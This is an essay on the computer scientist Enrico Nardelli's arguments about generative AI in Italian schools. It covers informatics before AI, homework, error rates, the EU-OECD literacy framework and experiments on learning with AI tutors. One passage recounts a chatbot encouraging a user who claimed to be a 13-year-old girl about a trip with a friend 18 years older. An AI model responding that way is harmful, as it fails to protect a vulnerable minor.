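# Enrico Nardelli on generative AI in Italian schools

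## Who Nardelli is, and why informatics should come before AI

Enrico Nardelli is an Italian computer scientist and a professor in the mathematics department of the University of Rome "Tor Vergata". He is a past president of Informatics Europe, an association of university departments and research laboratories, and directs the national laboratory "Informatics and School" of CINI, the Italian universities' consortium for informatics. He also promotes Programma il Futuro, a project that has worked with Italy's Ministry of Education and Merit for more than a decade to bring informatics into classrooms, and wrote the book *La rivoluzione informatica* ("The Informatics Revolution"). Informatics is the science of computing, which covers algorithms, data, programs and the abstract machines that run them. In much of his public writing, Nardelli insists that it is different from skill in using a phone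 or a word processor.

This campaign gained a new subject when OpenAI released its text generator, ChatGPT, at the end of 2022. Since March 2023 Nardelli has written in the online newspaper StartMAG, and on a personal blog, about schools' use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Broadly, he advises that pupils should not rely on such tools while they are still building basic skills, and holds that nobody can properly teach AI to a class that knows no informatics. The second view favours the subject he campaigns for and the laboratory he directs. That does not make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look outside his own circle when he reports, as he did in 2026, that the experts' answer to a question is "unequivocal".

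### Explaining AI and using AI

Nardelli puts two easily confused things before AI. The first is informatics, which he thinks pupils need before anyone can teach them how AI works. In *Artificial intelligence and schools*, Nardelli (2023) described AI as a highly specialised field within informatics, and compared explaining it without the basics to explaining differential and integral calculus to someone who has never had a mathematics class. Two months later, in *The ChatGPT storm and education*, Nardelli (2024) made a similar comparison about machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He wrote that a pupil who does not know what an algorithm (a finite list of exact steps) or an automaton (an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules) is has the same difficulty with machine learning as someone who knows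 only the four operations of arithmetic has with trigonometry. One can tell that person that trigonometry gives the distance between two trees on opposite banks of a river, but Nardelli calls this popular science, which is useful to a busy adult but not enough for a school.

He put it more sharply in September 2025 on the Nexa mailing list, in Marco Fioretti's thread *cose che ogni insegnante... Eccone una da Mantellini* (2025). He wrote that without informatics every digital device is magic, just as every industrial machine is magic to people who know no physics or chemistry. The concepts of informatics have been stable for almost a century, but pupils need time to absorb them, and he has in mind the ten years of compulsory schooling.

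Nardelli also wants pupils to have knowledge and practised skill in a subject before they use AI for it. In *Our children are not guinea pigs*, Nardelli (2023) observed that nobody gives small children electric cars to spare them the strenuous and sometimes painful work of learning to walk, and argued that pupils should not have calculators before they have developed adequate mathematical skills. In November 2023 he added that master's students can usefully criticise an AI-generated text because they already have the foundations of their field, since to criticise anything "you first have to know and know how to do". In April 2026, *Digital Tools and Learning* (Nardelli, 2026) returned to the calculator with a point from the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath: it frees someone who knows statistics to think about strategy, but stops a student who has not yet grasped the methods from ever grasping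 them.

A pupil can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Someone who knows the Punic Wars well and has never heard of an algorithm can catch a chatbot's mistakes about Hannibal but can't explain how the chatbot produced them, and the reverse is true of a fourteen-year-old who programs well but knows no ancient history. The two claims also have different supporters. The education writer Carl Hendrick, who has no stake in informatics, argues in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?* that a new medium creates no new literacy, and he calls for applying "existing domain knowledge". His argument is very close to Nardelli's view on using AI but doesn't support his view on explaining it.

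Nardelli holds that understanding how AI tools function requires informatics, but he does not make it a condition for every use of them. He wrote in November 2023 that the average person can use these tools, and he accepts that teachers and office staff may use them for repetitive work. He also allows collective use in class under a teacher's guidance, without requiring informatics. In June 2026, *Generative AI and learning* still began by distinguishing levels of schooling and separating pupils from teachers and staff.

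### A table of ten word pairs

A small example, invented here and not taken from Nardelli, helps to show how much informatics that understanding takes. A class writes six sentences on the board: "the cat sleeps" (twice), "the dog barks", "the cat chases the mouse", "the dog chases the cat" and "the mouse eats cheese". The pupils then count how often each word follows another, and find ten different pairs of neighbouring words.

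| Word | Next word | Count |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat | 4 |
| the | dog | 2 |
| the | mouse | 2 |
| cat | sleeps | 2 |
| cat | chases | 1 |
| dog | barks | 1 |
| dog | chases | 1 |
| chases | the | 2 |
| mouse | eats | 1 |
| eats | cheese | 1 |

To predict the word after "the", a pupil adds the three counts in its rows to get eight. "Cat" has four of the eight, a probability of 1/2, and "dog" and "mouse" have 1/4 each. If the class always takes the most likely word, it gets "the cat sleeps" and stops, because no pair begins with "sleeps". If it draws words at random in proportion to the counts, it can get "the dog chases the mouse", which nobody wrote on the board. The class then has to continue, because "mouse" is always followed by "eats" in the table, and it gets "the dog chases the mouse eats cheese". The probability of this is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1 in 32, since every other step is certain.

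To follow this exercise, a pupil needs counting, simple fractions and some notion of chance. The pupil also needs to repeat a rule until it no longer applies, which is an algorithm, and to see that the procedure keeps track of only the current word, which is the state of an automaton. Nardelli is right that both ideas are part of the explanation, but that does not mean pupils must learn them first. A ten-year-old can meet them in the exercise itself, and get a fair idea of why a machine can produce a fluent sentence that is both new and wrong.

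But the table leaves out most of a real system. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns pieces of words into long rows of numbers and calculates the next word from thousands of earlier ones, using billions of adjustable values rather than a list of pairs. Training changes those values in small steps, and the size and direction of each step come from the slope of an error function, which is found with calculus. Developers then train the model further on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers, and connect it to search engines and other programs. The comparison with trigonometry holds for all of this, but it is too strong for the basic idea, because a pupil who can change a count and work out how the prediction changes has learned more than the anecdote about two trees and a river.

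### AI literacy from primary school

The most developed alternative to Nardelli's proposal to teach informatics before AI is the AI Literacy Framework from the European Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. They published a draft in May 2025 and launched the final text on 18 June 2026, after more than 2,000 people had commented. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that those consulted wanted something teachers could use flexibly in the classroom rather than one more subject. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes the framework as a common reference for primary and secondary education.

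The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out 19 competences in four domains (Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI, Shape AI), each at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. Some of the activities need no computer. In one, pupils consider why random answers would sort rubbish badly. They then direct a classmate who plays a robot and sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed criteria, and watch what happens when a picture fits none of them. Finally, they discuss how patterns in collected data, such as a class survey, could improve the sorting. This basic-level activity teaches the difference between a program with written rules and machine learning, and it requires no earlier course in informatics.

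The AILit Framework brings in informatics last, whereas Nardelli would teach it first. In the framework, informatics appears in Shape AI, the domain in which pupils examine and improve AI systems. This domain draws on "computer science principles" and may need the help of computer science teachers, and pupils can manage it once they have the competences of the other three domains. The two positions still overlap. The framework's background notes describe AI systems as algorithms that combine step-by-step procedures with statistical inference, so a teacher explaining the notes has to explain what an algorithm is. Both sides also think that building or improving such systems takes informatics. They disagree about whether the robot game is already education about AI or still popular science.

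Nardelli supports his view here with an analogy, and the framework is backed by a consultation. A trial comparing classes that learn some informatics first with classes that begin with AI would give stronger evidence than either. In *Expanding the Scope of Computational Thinking in Artificial Intelligence for K-12 Education*, Kafai and Grover (2026) take a middle course and propose expanding computational thinking, the problem-solving side of school computing, to include AI.

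### Do the machines only calculate?

Nardelli's caution rests partly on his view of what these systems are. He calls every computing system a "cognitive machine", meaning that it derives data from other data by logical steps, without being aware of what it does or understanding what it produces. In March 2023 he described ChatGPT, one such machine, as working from a probabilistic model that contains statistics on the most plausible continuations of words and sentences. To avoid crediting it with more, he uses SALAMI (Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences), an acronym coined by Stefano Quintarelli. He argues that people see meaning everywhere, so the intelligence is "in the brain of the reader". He also blames the name "artificial intelligence". In *Artificiale o meccanica, questo è il problema*, Nardelli (2024) pointed out that the public learns from "artificial"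 what the thing is made of, but nothing about its functions.

In *Four reasons to scale back expectations for generative Artificial Intelligence*, Nardelli (2026) put the rate of hallucinations, false statements that a system presents as fact, at 15 to 25%. He attributed them to statistical learning and a lack of causal reasoning. He argued that systems succeed in professional examinations largely because they have memorised test material, and he expected no major leap until engineers combine the statistical approach with a symbolic one, which uses explicit rules and logic.

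Other Italian computer scientists reject parts of this. In May 2026 Nardelli helped promote an open letter, which Juan Carlos De Martin announced on the Nexa list in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). According to the letter, systems that seem to reason are combining patterns learned from data, without direct access to the world or any means of checking themselves. Giuseppe Attardi and Guido Vetere replied in *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). Vetere objected that current products no longer merely predict the next word, since they run in loops, use tools and evaluate their context. Attardi thought it pointless to deny a machine "human understanding" when nobody can define it, and cared only whether the machine performs the task. In a later *Re* (2026), signed Beppe, Attardi added that a single counterexample would refute the idea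 that models only rearrange information already in the data. Nardelli answered that text can be enough for understanding in mathematics, which needs no physical support, while in the rest of science reality is the final test. In a further *Re* (2026) he reserved the expression "the sense of words" for human beings.

Agreeing on a counterexample is harder than this suggests. One member of the list asked Attardi for reproducible examples, Quintarelli objected to the ones he offered, and Attardi replied that he had meant them to illustrate a procedure more than a result. Novelty alone would not settle the question, because even the table of ten pairs yields "the dog chases the mouse", which nobody wrote, just by rearranging. A convincing counterexample would have to be both new and correct in a way that recombination could reach only by luck.

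Attardi (2026), in another *Re*, also emphasized the model's design. He wrote that the learning mechanism fails in a network made of a single perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. He credits the successes of deep learning, the method behind today's language models, to progress in model architecture. This fairly corrects the picture of ChatGPT as a larger table of word pairs, but it doesn't settle whether a well-designed model understands what it produces.

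Vetere's objection is relevant to hallucinations, which Nardelli says these systems cannot correct themselves because they learn how often words appear near one another. But a product that looks up a source or runs a program, and then revises its answer, gets a correction from outside the model, so the statistical method alone does not determine how often the product is wrong. These checks can fail or never happen, though, and a pupil reading a confident paragraph still cannot tell a guess from knowledge.

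Nardelli's argument does not depend on whether these systems understand anything, which remains largely a matter of definition. In his comparison, a child who rides in an electric car does not learn to walk, even though the car works perfectly well. The same problem would arise with an AI tool that understood everything.

### Why study informatics if AI writes the software?

Informatics entered the National Curriculum Guidelines, the framework from which Italian schools draw their curricula, in January 2026. Almost immediately, Nardelli (2026) argued in *Informatics as a scientific discipline officially enters Italian schools* that even in the most advanced scenarios, AI will support the people who develop and manage software, not replace them. He expected that people would still have to set strategic direction, understand context and adapt systems to changing needs. He feared that politicians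 who didn't understand this would drop informatics just when it mattered most.

In March, in *The big illusion is over*, Nardelli (2026) cited a study by the firm GitClear in which the share of code that programmers add and then delete within two weeks rose from 3.05% in 2020 to 5.67% in 2024. He acknowledged that the correlation with AI use does not prove that AI caused the increase. He also cited the firm CodeRabbit, which found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-generated code as in human code, and the security company Veracode, which found at least one of ten critical weaknesses in 45% of such code. Stanford research he cited estimated the average productivity gain from AI at 10 to 20%. Nardelli concluded that people must keep reviewing what AI writes and that informatics graduates will always be in demand.

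All these figures describe the tools of 2025 or earlier. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. For the wider industry, Contini's *I Programmi scritti dai programmi, che nessuno vuole leggere* cites an estimate by the code-hosting site GitHub that AI writes 46% of all new code. Nardelli describes how the work is changing with specification-driven development, which gained ground in 2025. The developer describes what the whole system should do, refines that description step by step with the tool's help, and so becomes a developer of specifications. A person still sets the goal, which fits Nardelli's answer about strategic direction, but this leaves open whether the work will need as many people.

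Not everyone in the field shares his forecast, either. As Nardelli recalls, the heads of the large technology companies said in 2023, more or less unanimously, that generative AI would replace most software developers by 2025. They had products to sell, and the date passed without the replacement. But a forecast that came too early is weak evidence about the next ten years. A child who started primary school in 2026 will leave lower secondary school in about 2034. It would be rash to tell the parents that programmers will certainly be in demand by then. Nardelli's own recruitment figures hardly help, since in 2024 the 15 largest Silicon Valley companies hired 25% fewer people with less than a year's experience. He calls this suicidal for the companies, but a family might respond by choosing another career.

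Nardelli's argument about citizens does not depend on any such forecast. He wants the school subject to produce people who can understand and assess the systems around them and keep democratic control over them. Nardelli (2025), in *Perché insegnare informatica nella scuola*, also rests the case on social and cultural reasons. Schools teach biology to children who will never be doctors, and they can teach informatics to children who will never be programmers. Even if machines come to write all the software, people will still have to decide what it may do to them. Nardelli's slides *Informatica nella scuola e tecnologie aperte* say that decisions affecting people and society need the embodied intelligence of human beings. That is a view about who should decide, so it does not depend on what machines can do.

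Nardelli's case for teaching informatics has weak points. In the September 2025 thread, one correspondent saw little social use in the subject and preferred basic economics and law, arguing that knowing how a computer works is very far from knowing what the power of a few large companies does to society. Nardelli replied that one could say the same of physics and aeroplanes. His reply shows that knowing how something works has some value, but schools have to choose how to use limited hours, and he doesn't show that an hour of informatics is worth more to a future voter than an hour of law.

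It is also unclear how much informatics a citizen needs. Fuggetta (2026), in *Capire non basta*, distinguishes following a program that someone else wrote from starting with a problem and building the solution, and warns that practice in reading programs does not by itself teach someone to write them. Citizenship is a good reason for every pupil to learn to follow a program, but to justify having every pupil write programs, Nardelli needs something closer to his argument about walking, that people understand certain things only by doing them.

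## ChatGPT in homework and in the classroom

### Twenty lines on *War and Peace*

In January 2024 Nardelli gave three examples of what a pupil might ask ChatGPT for: the key events of the Punic Wars, the process of plant pollination, and a 20-line summary of *War and Peace*. Tolstoy's novel follows several Russian families from 1805 through Napoleon's invasion of 1812, with hundreds of characters and long digressions on the theory of history. To summarize it in 20 lines, a pupil has to read it, decide that Pierre, Andrei and Natasha matter more than nearly everyone else, and work out which events cause which. Most of the work is deciding what to leave out. The pupil then has to write sentences that make sense to someone who hasn't read the book.

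A pupil can paste an assignment about a novel into ChatGPT and get twenty lines in seconds. A second request makes them sound as if a fifteen-year-old wrote them. The teacher can still judge the text, but can't tell whether the pupil read the novel, chose what to keep or wrote any of the sentences. Pupils could always copy from a crib, but a suspicious teacher could find the original, and no crib covered every assignment, whereas ChatGPT writes a new text each time. Nardelli concludes that homework "becomes completely ineffective" as a way of assessing skills.

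Homework also gives pupils practice. Only the pupils who used ChatGPT lose that practice, whereas the teacher loses the assessment for the whole class, because the honest summaries look like the others. Nardelli counts summarising, arguing a position and presenting a point of view among the skills that every citizen needs, and he thinks that pupils who do not practise these at school will never acquire them. "Never" is too strong, since some adults learn to summarise at work, though few employers will correct their drafts as patiently as a teacher would.

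Nardelli wants teachers to give more weight to oral work and personal contact, with less homework and more work in class, rather than invent assignments that require ChatGPT. He says this takes smaller classes and more teachers, and admits it costs money. He gives no estimate, but argues that a country's future depends on its schools. He would value the change in any case, because he agrees with Plato that the emotional bond between master and student is a fundamental part of education.

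Rough arithmetic shows why Nardelli asks for smaller classes. Ten minutes of oral questioning per pupil takes more than four hours of lessons for one assignment in a class of 25, and three hours in a class of 18. Pupils can also read a few chapters at home and write their summary by hand in class, which takes an hour of lessons and no extra staff. Neither method replaces the practice that honest pupils used to get at home. If homework shrinks and school hours stay the same, they will practise less, and practice is what he most wants to protect.

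### Errors that a beginner cannot spot

Others argue from the same facts that schools should instead let pupils experiment with these tools now, because they will use them as adults and will learn better that way. Nardelli answered with five objections. Some would lose their force if the tools became more accurate, and others if a public body ran the tools, so each should be considered separately.

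Nardelli first warns that the tools often produce answers that seem correct but are not, and that only someone who already knows the subject can see what is wrong. Pupils are at school to acquire that knowledge, so they risk learning things that are false or distorted by prejudice and stereotypes. Suppose that in the twenty lines Prince Andrei dies on the battlefield of Borodino. Anyone who has read the novel knows that he is wounded there and dies weeks later, nursed by Natasha, but a pupil who hasn't read it would find the false version just as believable. In *The slop of generative AI*, Nardelli (2025) extended the point to adults, after a consulting firm had to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained invented citations.

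In February 2026, Nardelli estimated the rate of such errors at 15 to 25%, which he called unacceptable for most decisions of any consequence. He did not name a test behind the estimate. That autumn, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, published rates between 4% and 59%, but these measure something else and so neither confirm nor refute his figure.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how the firm's test works. The original version has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and they are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model has no web search or other tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

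incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong rather than partial answers or some form of "I don't know".

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped the questions that had become too easy, puts the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Carbon's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54. Together with its 11% rate, this means it was right on about 59 questions in 100 and wrong on about 5. A model that knew as much but guessed at Astra's rate would be wrong on about 24.

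That result happens to fall inside Nardelli's range, but only for questions meant for experts. If a model gets 97 of 100 easier questions right, a rate of 59% means about two wrong answers. This is only an illustration, since the rate may change with difficulty, and Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their comparisons to other sets of questions. Developers' own figures add to the confusion. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the same model, it changed the reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

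An error rate of 15 to 25% is probably too high for a leading model in late 2026 when the question is about the key events of the Punic Wars or the plot of a very famous novel. But pupils do not always have a leading model. Google was still offering Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) in late October. Better accuracy therefore weakens this objection but does not remove it. Rare errors may also be harder to catch, because readers stop looking for them. But textbooks contain errors too, and it would be hard to exclude a tool on this ground if it made no more errors than a textbook. Public ownership would not help by itself, since a ministry's chatbot could be just as wrong about Prince Andrei as a company's.

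### Ownership, practice and consent

Nardelli also objects that large technology companies control these tools, with "a complete lack of oversight" of how they work, what data went into their training and what security tests the companies ran. He was writing just after European negotiators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and days after *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly training their tools on its articles without permission. The Act has since become law, so the lack of oversight is no longer "complete". Galli (2025) discusses the new responsibilities it brings for schools and universities in *L'intelligenza artificiale nella didattica*. The rest of Nardelli's objection would still apply if the tools became more accurate, because a tool can answer questions about Tolstoy correctly even if the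 company that made it doesn't disclose how it was trained. A publicly run tool would resolve the objection if outsiders could inspect its training data and security tests.

Nardelli also objects to the unpaid work people do when they use a tool that is still in development, because they help the company improve a product it may later sell back to them. He sees this as a repeat of the mistake people made with social platforms, which collected their data and now profit from it. He writes that he shudders when he hears that teachers need training in prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to an AI system.

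This objection came up again in April 2025 on the Nexa mailing list. Monica Palmirani, a professor of legal informatics at the University of Bologna, suggested that an example under discussion would be excellent for training new generations to use generative AI. Nardelli (2025) replied that he was not convinced this made sense in schools that no longer managed to provide a good basic education, and asked why they should supply yet more free labour to multinationals. He added that he did not want to hide the tools or pretend they did not exist, and that teachers could discuss them as part of a general education in "digital awareness", just as they discuss the prejudices that computer systems can encode.

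His point about time is the stronger of the two. One class's requests add very little to what a company already learns from its other users, but the time pupils spend on them is taken from reading. Galli sets out a case for Palmirani's side, in which learning to write prompts means learning to think. The pupil has to specify an operation, such as analysing or comparing, set its limits, check the answer and try again. This argument has some merit, but a pupil can ask ChatGPT to explain why Natasha breaks off her engagement only if the pupil already knows that she does. A good prompt about the novel therefore comes after the reading, as Nardelli would have it.

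Pupils' work in improving ChatGPT would still be unpaid if its answers became more accurate. A publicly run tool would address this objection, since Nardelli wrote in November 2023 that free contributions would be acceptable if the community owned the tool and everyone benefited from the improvements. A contract that barred a company from training its models on pupils' requests would also solve much of the problem.

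Nardelli's objection about practice applies, he wrote, "even if GenAI tools always provided correct answers", since a pupil who hands in a perfect twenty-line summary written by the tool has not summarised anything. As with the child in the electric car, it makes no difference how accurate the tool is or who runs it. The objection assumes that the tool does the exercise. If it only prompts the pupil to explain why the battle of Austerlitz is missing from a draft, the pupil still has to do the summarising, and only experiments can show how much such a tool helps or harms.

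Nardelli also warns that dependence on very few sources creates a strong risk of "social indoctrination", above all in the humanities, whereas studying from books accustoms pupils to different viewpoints and ways of presenting a subject. Accuracy would reduce this risk only a little, because two accurate accounts of the Risorgimento, Italy's unification in the nineteenth century, can leave out very different things. A publicly run tool could even increase the risk, because if every pupil in Italy asked the same state chatbot about Fascism, whoever was in government would have an influence that no textbook publisher has.

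Finally, Nardelli finds it astonishing that people encourage minors to use experimental technology without a serious ethical evaluation. When he and his colleagues compared two ways of teaching an informatics concept in primary schools, they needed the approval of an ethics committee. He asks readers to imagine the Wright brothers carrying passengers while still developing their aeroplanes. His first article on the subject, in March 2023, gave an example of a risk other than factual error. It described an exchange, publicised by Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, in which a user who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl mentioned a trip with a friend 18 years older, and the chatbot responded only with encouragement.

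The comparison with his own research is not quite fair, because ethics committees review studies, and teachers do not ask them for permission to change textbooks or try a new way of explaining fractions. Nardelli would have to show that generative AI is riskier than such everyday changes, and its use of children's personal data is a good reason to think it is. His objection would still apply to a more accurate tool or a publicly run one until someone had established what regular use does to children. A ministry that tried out its own chatbot on thousands of classes would be much closer to running an experiment than a single curious teacher is.

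### What Nardelli allows

Nardelli's advice varies with the user's role and level of education, and none of it amounts to a ban. Most of it dates from November 2023 and January 2024.

| Who | What Nardelli accepts | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in class | Collective use and critical discussion | The teacher guides it and suits it to their age |
| Pupils in technical institutes for informatics | Scientific and technological training in AI | Their teachers receive training as well |
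| Teachers | Drafting exercises, exam questions, presentations and simple explanations | They know the subject and review the output |
| Administrative staff | Repetitive tasks | They protect personal data |
| Master's students | Criticising papers that an AI tool has written | They already have the foundations of their field |

Nardelli makes an exception for the technical institutes because most of their pupils want a job straight after their diploma, and AI will affect the work they do. He thinks the exercise for master's students is far less relevant in schools, yet he recommends critical discussion in class. These views are consistent if the teacher supplies the knowledge that the pupils lack. For example, a class that has read ten chapters of *War and Peace* could look for what is missing from ChatGPT's summary of them, with help from a teacher who has read the whole novel.

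Nardelli opposes banning tools like ChatGPT because pupils have them on their phones and he expects strict rules to work only for a short while. He would rather inform pupils and raise their awareness.

Nardelli is just as firmly against letting pupils get a first evaluation of their homework from an AI tool at home. He calls the idea rather odd, since they might as well have the tool write the homework too. That is more of a jibe than an argument, because a pupil who writes a summary and then asks for comments has done the exercise. His better reason is that the pupils who most need feedback are the least able to notice when it is wrong. How much this matters depends on how often the feedback is wrong and on the alternative, which for many pupils in the evening is no feedback.

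Roberto Dolci, another member of the Nexa list, would leave such decisions to teachers. After Nardelli dismissed an article about the supposed benefits of remote lessons as advertising in July 2024, Dolci (2024) answered with the story of a Latin teacher in Boston who was happy to have adopted ChatGPT. It saved her time on paperwork and messages to parents, and she used it to teach her pupils to build a linear, logical thought that they could then translate into other languages. Dolci called himself a pragmatist, and would rather give teachers a tool and let them experiment than hope that some enlightened authority would regulate it.

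Nardelli already accepts using AI for paperwork, and the Latin lessons may well count as guided use in class, so the two men are closer than the exchange suggests. But Dolci would let teachers experiment before deciding, whereas Nardelli wants caution until researchers know more. One satisfied teacher is weak evidence of what pupils learn, and thousands of teachers experimenting separately won't provide much better evidence unless someone compares their results.

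### What pupils already do

Whether schools can follow Nardelli's advice depends partly on how many pupils already use these tools. The figure usually given for Italy is 83%, for the 2024-25 school year, from *Generazione AI* (Bidut, Dini and colleagues, 2025), a report by the think tank Tortuga. According to Galli, this is the share of pupils who had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, so it could include pupils who asked a single question unrelated to homework.

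Bidut and colleagues surveyed 3,564 teachers but only 294 pupils, all from upper secondary schools. They recruited respondents from courses on generative AI and produced the report with Yellow Tech, a company that sells AI training. Pupils on such courses are probably keener on AI than their classmates, so 83% may be too high for Italian pupils of that age in 2025. The figure also doesn't cover pupils in primary and lower secondary school, where Nardelli's warnings are strongest.

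The pupils most often used the tools to check their own answers (56%), which is very close to the feedback that Nardelli calls an odd idea. They also used them to get ideas for essays or research (47%), write texts (41%) and solve exercises in mathematics, science or informatics (37%). Only 6.5% used them to make concept maps or clarify difficult topics. So some pupils do have these tools write for them, like the pupil in Nardelli's example who has ChatGPT write the twenty lines, but even in this keen group more pupils used them to check their work.

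Nardelli thinks it obvious that pupils will use AI for their homework, yet 35.6% of the teachers believed that their pupils never used it. Two in three said they would give a higher mark to weaker work that a pupil had done alone than to better work done with AI. They can apply that rule to a summary written in front of them, but they would have to guess whether a pupil had used AI for one written at home.

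In June 2026 Nardelli wrote that pupils will inevitably take shortcuts and should only have access to restricted tools, which give hints prepared by the teacher and withhold complete answers. He thought this was feasible in class, with more work for teachers, but "impossible to achieve when the student is at home".

Using and discussing ChatGPT together in class is easier to arrange, since it requires one screen and a teacher who knows the subject. It could also reach the pupils who will keep using ChatGPT at home whatever the school advises. Few schools seem to have done even this. In another Italian survey that Galli cites, only 18% of pupils said they had received clear guidance on using AI at school.

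## What the experiments on AI and learning show

Nardelli draws on research most fully in *Generative AI and learning: primum non nocere*, which StartMAG published on 15 June 2026. The Latin phrase is a medical maxim meaning "first, do no harm". In the article, he relies on a trial with about a thousand school pupils, a trial with 52 software engineers, an experiment with 91 university students and two surveys of adults.

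A pupil who solves ten equations with ChatGPT may not be able to solve an eleventh alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, therefore separates what people produce with a tool from what they can do without it. Nardelli's argument about practice concerns the second, which the trials with the pupils and the engineers test most directly.

### Two versions of a mathematics tutor

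In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment at a large secondary school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades nine to eleven took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session the teacher went over a topic on the board, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

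The researchers varied only how the pupils practised. Some classes, chosen at random, had just their notes and textbook. Others had laptops with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in a plain chat window that gave full answers on request. The remaining classes used GPT-4 with hidden instructions to give hints and never the whole solution. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions for it contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a typical mistake, taking the slope to be 2. If a pupil had not started, the model was to prompt the pupil to say what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

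These scores are out of 100. For each of the two tools, the score is the average for classes with no tool plus the researchers' estimate of that tool's effect.

| Tool during practice | Practice | Exam without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Constrained | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the unrestricted tool did 48% better in practice than pupils who had only a textbook, but 17% worse on the exam. Pupils with the constrained tool scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam.

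Nardelli writes that the loss is "smaller" with a constrained tool, which understates the result. The estimated loss was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a later version of their 2024 paper published in the journal PNAS in 2025, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues call the harm "largely mitigated". As far as this experiment could measure, the constraints removed the harm but produced no gain. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected pupils with the constrained tool to do better than those with no tool.

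The unrestricted tool might have done harm by misleading pupils or by doing the work for them. It could often have misled them, because their most common message was "What is the answer?" and GPT-4 answered that correctly only 51% of the time. But pupils did no worse on exam questions that matched the problems where GPT-4 made the most logical errors, and there was only weak evidence that its arithmetic errors lowered their scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the tool as a "crutch" and copied from it.

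This supports Nardelli's objection that a pupil loses the practice even when the answers are right, but only indirectly, because no class had an unrestricted tool that was always right. The constrained tool also differed from the unrestricted one in two ways, by withholding solutions and by having correct ones to work from.

The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those with the unrestricted tool did not think they had learned less, and those with the constrained tool thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. A school would therefore learn very little by asking its pupils whether either tool had helped.

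This experiment has limits. The exam came straight after the practice session, so the experiment did not measure what the pupils remembered a month later. The pupils all attended one school, where three quarters had two parents with college degrees and more than 60% had private tutors. Today's leading models would get nearly all these problems right, so pupils who copied the answers would score higher in the practice session without getting any more practice at solving problems.

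### What 52 engineers learned

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those with the assistant finished the features about two minutes sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the study on its website.

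The engineers scored 17 percentage points lower, a drop of a quarter from the other group's score. The pupils scored 5.4 points lower, a drop of 17% from a low score. Summaries often give both losses as 17%, which mixes percentage points with a relative drop. In standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of scores, the engineers' loss was about 0.74 and the pupils' about 0.19.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the engineers who had the assistant by how they had used it.

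| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check code | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who worked without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. Nardelli reports that the low scorers had delegated nearly everything, while the high scorers had the assistant evaluate their work and explain how things functioned. He is right about the explanations, but the engineers who relied on the assistant to check their code scored lowest, and the two who scored highest let it write the code first.

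The correct version would have better supported Nardelli's distrust of AI feedback on homework, because the last row is the closest the trial comes to a pupil who has ChatGPT find and fix the mistakes in an exercise. Four people are very little evidence, though. Nardelli does report the researchers' warning that they had not shown a causal link. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

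The trial also complicates Nardelli's distinction between adults, who have already acquired their skills, and pupils, who have not. The engineers could already program, but they learned less about Trio with the assistant. Aysa Fan treats being a learner as relative to a particular skill, so a professional can be a beginner with an unfamiliar library. On this view, the distinction depends on whether people have already learned to do what the tool does for them, and age is only a rough guide to that.

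### Surveys and the irony of automation

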